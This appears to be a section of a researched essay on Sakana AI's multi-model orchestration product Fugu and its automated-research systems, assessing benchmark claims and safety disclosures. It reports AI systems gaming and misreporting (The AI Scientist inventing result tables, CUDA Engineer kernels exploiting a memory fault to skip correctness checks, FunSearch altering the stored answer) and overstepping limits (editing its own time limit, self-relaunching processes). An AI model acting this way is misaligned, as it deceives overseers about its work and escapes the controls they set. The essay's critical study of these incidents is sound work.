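The paper on Transformer² distinguishes adaptation inside a single model from systems in which several models share the work. Tang's group studied the second kind in two further papers, both accepted at ICLR 2026. Trinity is a small coordinator, trained by evolution, that passes a problem among language models over several turns and assigns each the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The Conductor is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write instructions for other models. Sakana Fugu, a commercial product released in June 2026, is built on both. The Fugu team's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) lists Tang as team and project lead.

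The team describes Fugu as a large-scale counterpart of model merging, but one that also works with closed models. An orchestrator only needs to send requests and read the replies, so Fugu can use Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the leading models in its original pool.

#### Fugu: picking one worker at a time

The standard Fugu model is a router. A language model reads the conversation, and a small added layer, the selection head, turns its internal state into one score for each worker model. Fugu uses these scores to choose which worker receives the request. It never writes any text, which keeps the delay short. Training adjusts only the selection head and the SVF multipliers for some of the language model's matrices, which together are few enough numbers for an evolution strategy to handle.

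Training has two stages. In the first, the team ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers, and turned the average scores s₁, s₂, … into target probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. If three workers solve a problem in 100%, 75% and 0% of their attempts and τ is 0.5, the targets are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Fugu learns to reproduce these proportions, so it isn't penalised heavily for choosing a worker that is nearly as good as the best.

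In the second stage, Fugu directs whole coding sessions, with file edits, tool calls and error messages, and scores 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A worker that reasons well may still use tools badly, which only shows in a full session. The team optimised the score with sep-CMA-ES, a version of CMA-ES that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it stores one number per parameter instead of one per pair of parameters. They found this more stable than applying the first kind of training to these sessions.

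#### Fugu-Ultra: writing a workflow

Fugu-Ultra is slower and builds on the Conductor. It writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the number of the worker assigned to it, and a list of the earlier steps whose results that worker may read. In training, a plan scored 0 if the software could not parse it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several plans for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

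The team kept the workers partly isolated because, when they could all read each other's actions, the others followed the approach of whichever acted first. In one test task, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 build a software package server and then had Claude Opus 4.8 look for risks. Opus found that GPT-5.5's check of the server had reached a leftover process instead, and GPT-5.5 used the findings to finish the job. The team chose this example to illustrate how a workflow can help, so it doesn't show how often one does.

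#### Benchmarks

In June 2026, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring of the three workers named above. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fugu-Ultra scored 82.1, the standard Fugu 80.2 and GPT-5.5 78.2. Most of the other models' scores came from their developers or public leaderboards, so the test set-ups were not always identical.

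Routing can also hurt performance. The standard Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Opus. A router that sent every step to Opus should have scored about as well as Opus, so Fugu was probably choosing weaker workers much of the time.

Sakana AI's release announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, placed Fugu-Ultra "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in its pool of models. It also presented Fugu as protection against export controls, since the system can switch to other models if one provider cuts off access. The news site The Decoder pointed out that Fugu's options shrink if several providers restrict access at once, and that the announcement did not address how much orchestration adds to token use and cost.

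Sakana has since updated the system several times. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a cheaper model that draws on a larger pool of models, including many open ones. Sakana AI reports on its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, that the second version of Fugu-Ultra had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five is Sakana's own internal test.

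### The AutoResearch test

One demonstration in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* automates AI research with AutoResearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the change if validation bits per byte falls. Validation bits per byte is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training.

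Each system ran 123 experiments without human help, which took about 14 hours on one GPU, and repeated the process three times with different random seeds. The three rival systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the team did not disclose which was which.

| Agent | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
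| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

The figures do not support the team's conclusion that orchestration "can outperform any individual frontier agent" on this kind of task. Fugu-Ultra led Model C by 0.0007, less than either system's standard deviation. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0013, nearly twice the gap, so this lead could easily be chance. If the spread stayed the same, detecting such a difference reliably would take roughly 80 runs of each system. The lead over Model B could also be chance. Only the lead over Model A, at about three standard errors, looks reliable.

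The team called the gains modest but pointed out that Fugu-Ultra also had the best single run. That is weak evidence of an advantage, because a system with more variable results is more likely to produce an unusually good run. The team also wrote that Fugu-Ultra improved consistency, but its results varied more than those of Models A and C. A fair reading is that Fugu-Ultra did about as well as the best single model, which is still notable for an automated researcher but isn't evidence that combining models helped. In December 2026, the product page still presented the result as a sign that orchestration can beat any single frontier model at machine learning research.

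### Safety and independent tests

Neither the technical report nor the release announcement contains a safety evaluation. The report's appendices cover benchmark settings and further demonstrations, including a Rubik's Cube solver, blindfold chess and stock trading. The closest thing to a safety evaluation in the announcement is a quotation from one user, a security engineer, who said that Fugu stayed within the scope of a security assessment and avoided destructive actions.

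The worker models presumably keep their safety training, but orchestration could weaken its effect. A worker in Fugu-Ultra receives one instruction and selected earlier results, so it might carry out part of a harmful request that it would have refused if it had seen the whole. It is unknown whether this happens in practice. The rewards described in the report covered correct answers, completed tasks and readable plans, and none penalised harmful behaviour. Outsiders would also struggle to trace the problem, because Sakana treats Fugu's choice of models as proprietary and does not show it to users.

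Sakana took more precautions with Fugu-Cyber, a version for computer security released in July 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, reports a success rate of 86.9% on CyberGym, a test of analysing real software vulnerabilities. The company's usage policy forbids offensive misuse, and staff review every access application by hand. These measures limit who can use the model but do not test what it will do for approved users or whether it stays within its instructions. In the same announcement, Sakana complained of "fearmongering" about the cyber capabilities of frontier models and argued that companies struggle to use such models without expert staff.

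There is little independent evidence on Fugu's performance. The Decoder reported that early outside tests were less favorable than Sakana's own, with criticism of speed and cost. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the orchestration recipes, datasets, architectures and parameter counts among the details Sakana has not disclosed. Without these details, outsiders can test the service but cannot rebuild it to find out how much of its performance comes from the orchestrator and how much from the models it calls.

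## Automated AI research at Sakana and how the papers treat its risks

In the AutoResearch test, Fugu-Ultra edited one training program to lower one number. Nearly two years earlier, Sakana and its academic partners had tried to automate a machine learning researcher's whole job, from choosing the question to reviewing the finished paper.

### The AI Scientist

Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues described the first version in August 2024, in *The AI Scientist*. The user supplies a template, which is a small working experiment such as a program that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. The system then goes through four stages:

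1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes research ideas, rates them, and searches the Semantic Scholar database to discard any that are too close to existing papers.
2. **Experiments.** Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template to test the idea. If a run fails or takes too long, the system sends the error back to Aider, which can try again up to four times. The system runs up to five rounds of experiments and takes notes on each.
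3. **Writing.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, and the system searches for references.
4. **Review.** A reviewer based on GPT-4o scores the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Lu and colleagues checked the automated reviewer against real decisions on 500 conference papers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier study. But it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17%.

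The team ran the system on three topics with four language models. The table combines the results for all three topics. A score of 6 means "weak accept".

| Model | Ideas | Finished papers | Approximate cost per paper | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 83 | $9 | 3.8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 45 | $20 | 3.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 90 | $0.33 | 3.2 | 5 |
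| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | $5 | 2.2 | 3 |

The advertised cost of less than $15 a paper holds for every model except GPT-4o, which often failed to produce a document that would compile. The claim that the papers can meet the acceptance standard of a top conference is based on Claude's best papers, as judged by the team's own reviewer, and the typical paper fell well short of that standard.

Lu and colleagues openly reported the system's errors. It sometimes implemented an idea wrongly or misjudged which of two numbers was larger. An early prompt told it to always include ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. Some of its language-modelling ideas gave the model access to the text it was supposed to predict, which improved only the score. The team advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints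 worth following up.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reached harsher conclusions in an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked the system for ways to make recommendation software use less energy. It labelled all 12 ideas novel, including two that the team had supplied and knew were not. Coding errors stopped five of the experiments, and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was meant to compare several settings but used the same one throughout, and the paper still reported a benefit. The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious faults.

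Beel and colleagues paid about $6 a paper in model fees. The work also took people 25 hours, or about three and a half hours a paper, not counting installation. They compared the output to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, but called the speed and cost remarkable. They used one dataset and GPT-4o, which did worse than Claude in the original study, so other models may fail less often than they found.

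*Nature* published a later version of the work in March 2026. Yamada and colleagues added a mode that writes its own starting code instead of relying on a template, tries many variations in parallel, and builds on the most promising ones. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers it produced to an ICLR 2025 workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

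This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass such a review, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. The team had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, though it did not edit them. It judged that none of its three submissions was good enough for the main conference.

Tang's connection to this work is slight. Both AI Scientist papers thank him for feedback, and the 2024 paper cites *Large Language Models as Evolution Strategies*, which he wrote with Robert Lange and Yingtao Tian, as an example of using a language model to combine earlier solutions into new ones. Lange is also a lead author of both AI Scientist papers.

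### Code that changed its own limits

The 2024 paper reports several cases where the system's code did something the team had not expected. In one run, the system added a command that made the experiment relaunch itself, and Python processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model at every training step, using nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran too long, it "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" instead of making them faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

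Two years later, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, gave more detail on the time limit. It reported that the limit was two hours and that the system changed it to four. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and The AI Scientist.

Neither account specifies which file held the limit or whether any experiment ran longer as a result. If the system changed only the experiment file, the edit probably had no effect, because in the 2024 design the program that launches the experiment sets the limit. That program also detects a timeout and reports it to Aider, and Yamada and colleagues give the timeout as 7,200 seconds, the same two hours. However, Dharna and colleagues describe the edited files as the system's own "execution scripts", so it may have edited the launcher too.

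The two accounts also differ on how well the team had isolated the system. In 2024, Lu and colleagues wrote that it had "minimal direct sandboxing", while in the 2026 account the developers recall a "controlled sandbox". Both could be true if the software had no isolation of its own but the team ran it on a separate machine. But one run filled nearly a terabyte of storage and another multiplied its processes, so any sandbox was not limiting either very well. The earlier description is more specific and dates from the time of the work, so it deserves more weight. It also makes the later paper's phrase for these events, "breaks out of constraints", sound too dramatic.

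The edit to the time limit looks much like ordinary debugging. Aider's job was to fix code that had failed, and programmers often raise the limit when a run times out. Neither account mentions an instruction to leave the limit alone or any attempt to hide the change. The same tendency to change whatever blocked a run was useful elsewhere. The team had forgotten to create an output folder in one template, and the system corrected the mistake in every successful run.

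Lu and colleagues nevertheless thought that a system that bypasses the experimenter's constraints could have implications for AI safety. In their 2026 account, the developers go further and describe both the edit and the relaunching as "sneaky ways to run code for longer". The 2024 paper had not connected the relaunching with the time limit. Neither account reports how often such edits occurred across hundreds of runs, so the accounts are poor evidence of a general tendency to remove constraints.

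They are better evidence about where to put a limit. A limit that an agent can edit works only until the agent changes it, for whatever reason. In another case from *AI Finds A Way*, a system controlling an experimental fusion reactor steadied the plasma with magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The engineers solved this simply by taking those coils out of the system's control and retraining it.

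### Remedies and warnings

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, with limits on storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. These measures would have limited the storage problem and reduced the risk from unfamiliar libraries, but they would not stop the system from inventing results. For that problem, the team recommends checking the code by hand and, in future, automatic verification.

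The team's main worry for the scientific community was that generated papers would overwhelm reviewers. It wanted authors to label any paper or review that was substantially AI-generated. It also warned that a system asked to create interesting software could produce malware. The team said that a system with access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments, could create dangerous viruses or poisons before anyone intervened, even if its user intended no harm. The paper's experiments involved only small machine learning programs, so these are warnings about later systems rather than findings. Lu and colleagues called on the field to make safe exploration an immediate priority. They also suggested that the system might one day do research on its own code.

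In 2026, Yamada and colleagues gave more space to the effects on science as an institution. They kept the concern about peer review and added concerns about inflated credentials, uncredited use of other people's ideas, and scientists losing their jobs. In their limitations section, they briefly mention "unethical or dangerous experiments," call for more research on safe exploration, and leave further discussion to a supplement. That section does not repeat the examples of malware and viruses or the incidents with self-edited code. Their precautions also focused more on science as an institution. The team obtained approval from a university ethics board and from the conference, and decided in advance to withdraw every paper to avoid setting a precedent before the community had agreed on rules. These steps protect reviewers and the scientific record but do not limit what the system's code can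 do while it runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Tang was directly involved in another Sakana system whose programs got around a check. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), dated 20 February, lists him fifth of six authors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips, and a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, but few people can write them well.

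The system first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into a working kernel. It then improves the kernel by evolutionary search. In each round, language models receive up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and write four new ones. The system tests these for correctness and speed and adds the results to its records. As in an evolution strategy, the search depends entirely on the score, so a kernel that can pass the correctness test without doing the computation will look very fast.

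Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, as Hackster.io reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The paper's median speedup was much smaller, at 1.34 times across 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, or 1.52 times counting only the 186 tasks on which the kernel at least matched PyTorch. A few operations appeared to run more than 50 times faster.

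Outsiders could not reproduce the claimed gains. A Twitter user, main_horse, examined the kernels and found that some had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) commented that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged in a statement that the problem affected "a number of cases". The corrected paper says it affected "a small percentage of cases", without giving a figure, and reports that the team has since strengthened the evaluation code.

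METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already identified faulty tasks in KernelBench. Lange and colleagues cite this work but kept the full set of tasks so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. They checked their best kernels for exploits but evidently missed some.

In September, the same six people published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They reran an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and found an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 after they removed the tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had appeared 50 to 120 times faster by exploiting flaws in the tasks, for example by leaving out redundant operations or assuming particular inputs. The memory fault, by contrast, was in Sakana's own evaluation code. The two studies use different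 averages and sets of tasks, so 1.49 is not a corrected version of the February figure.

The team's new benchmark tests each kernel with several starting conditions and input sizes. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, but on two simple operations the advantage shrank when the input size changed. The team also added language models that check kernels for errors before the hardware test. These raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% in the main type of task. They save time but are a weak safeguard on their own, since they classified only 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, and the team had tuned each on just 30 examples. *AI Finds A Way* describes two other projects in which a search came to exploit errors in the model that evaluated its results.

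That collection also includes a close parallel to the memory exploit. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, thought systems were especially prone to this kind of reward hacking when they write code and are scored on running it. The AI CUDA Engineer and Fugu's AutoResearch test both work this way.

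The February paper, which Tang co-wrote, has a section on limitations and ethics that asks users to test generated kernels in a sandbox and have people review them carefully, especially for safety-critical uses. It also warns that engineers may lose work. The September impact statement instead discusses unequal access to powerful models and chips, and the environmental cost. The revised paper treats cheating mainly as a flaw in benchmarks. That is fair for these kernels, but a better benchmark only closes the loopholes its designers have thought of.

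### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

In June 2026, Sakana set up a group to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve the methods or code used to build AI systems. The announcement, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, presents The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine as part of the groundwork. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project, coding agents rewrote their own software and more than doubled their score on a programming benchmark.

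In the announcement, Sakana lists three failures it had seen in such systems: evolutionary searches that drift away from the conditions they were designed for, self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and "agents that find shortcuts around the constraints they were given". Sakana calls these the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement, a stronger admission than appears in either AI Scientist paper. The company promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build in "verifiable safeguards from the start". It does not describe the safeguards or say who would verify them.

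The safeguards matter because of what the lab plans to automate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed, external test from those that can also change the test or the process of improvement. It finds that nearly all published work is of the first kind. The AI CUDA Engineer was too, and it still found a way around its test. Sakana's plan includes a phase in which agents "write, benchmark, and verify" the code of their own underlying models. It took an outsider to find the February 2025 error, and a similar one would be harder to catch if the agents also controlled the verification.

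Sakana has since moved closer to this plan. At a symposium in Tokyo in October, its chief executive, David Ha, described plans to train language models from scratch and refine them through a self-improvement loop run by The AI Scientist (Sakana AI, 2026). Takuya Akiba, who led the 2024 work on model merging and is now chief scientist, announced the first series of these models, provisionally named Sawara. Sakana expects to release a small version in spring 2027 if development goes well.
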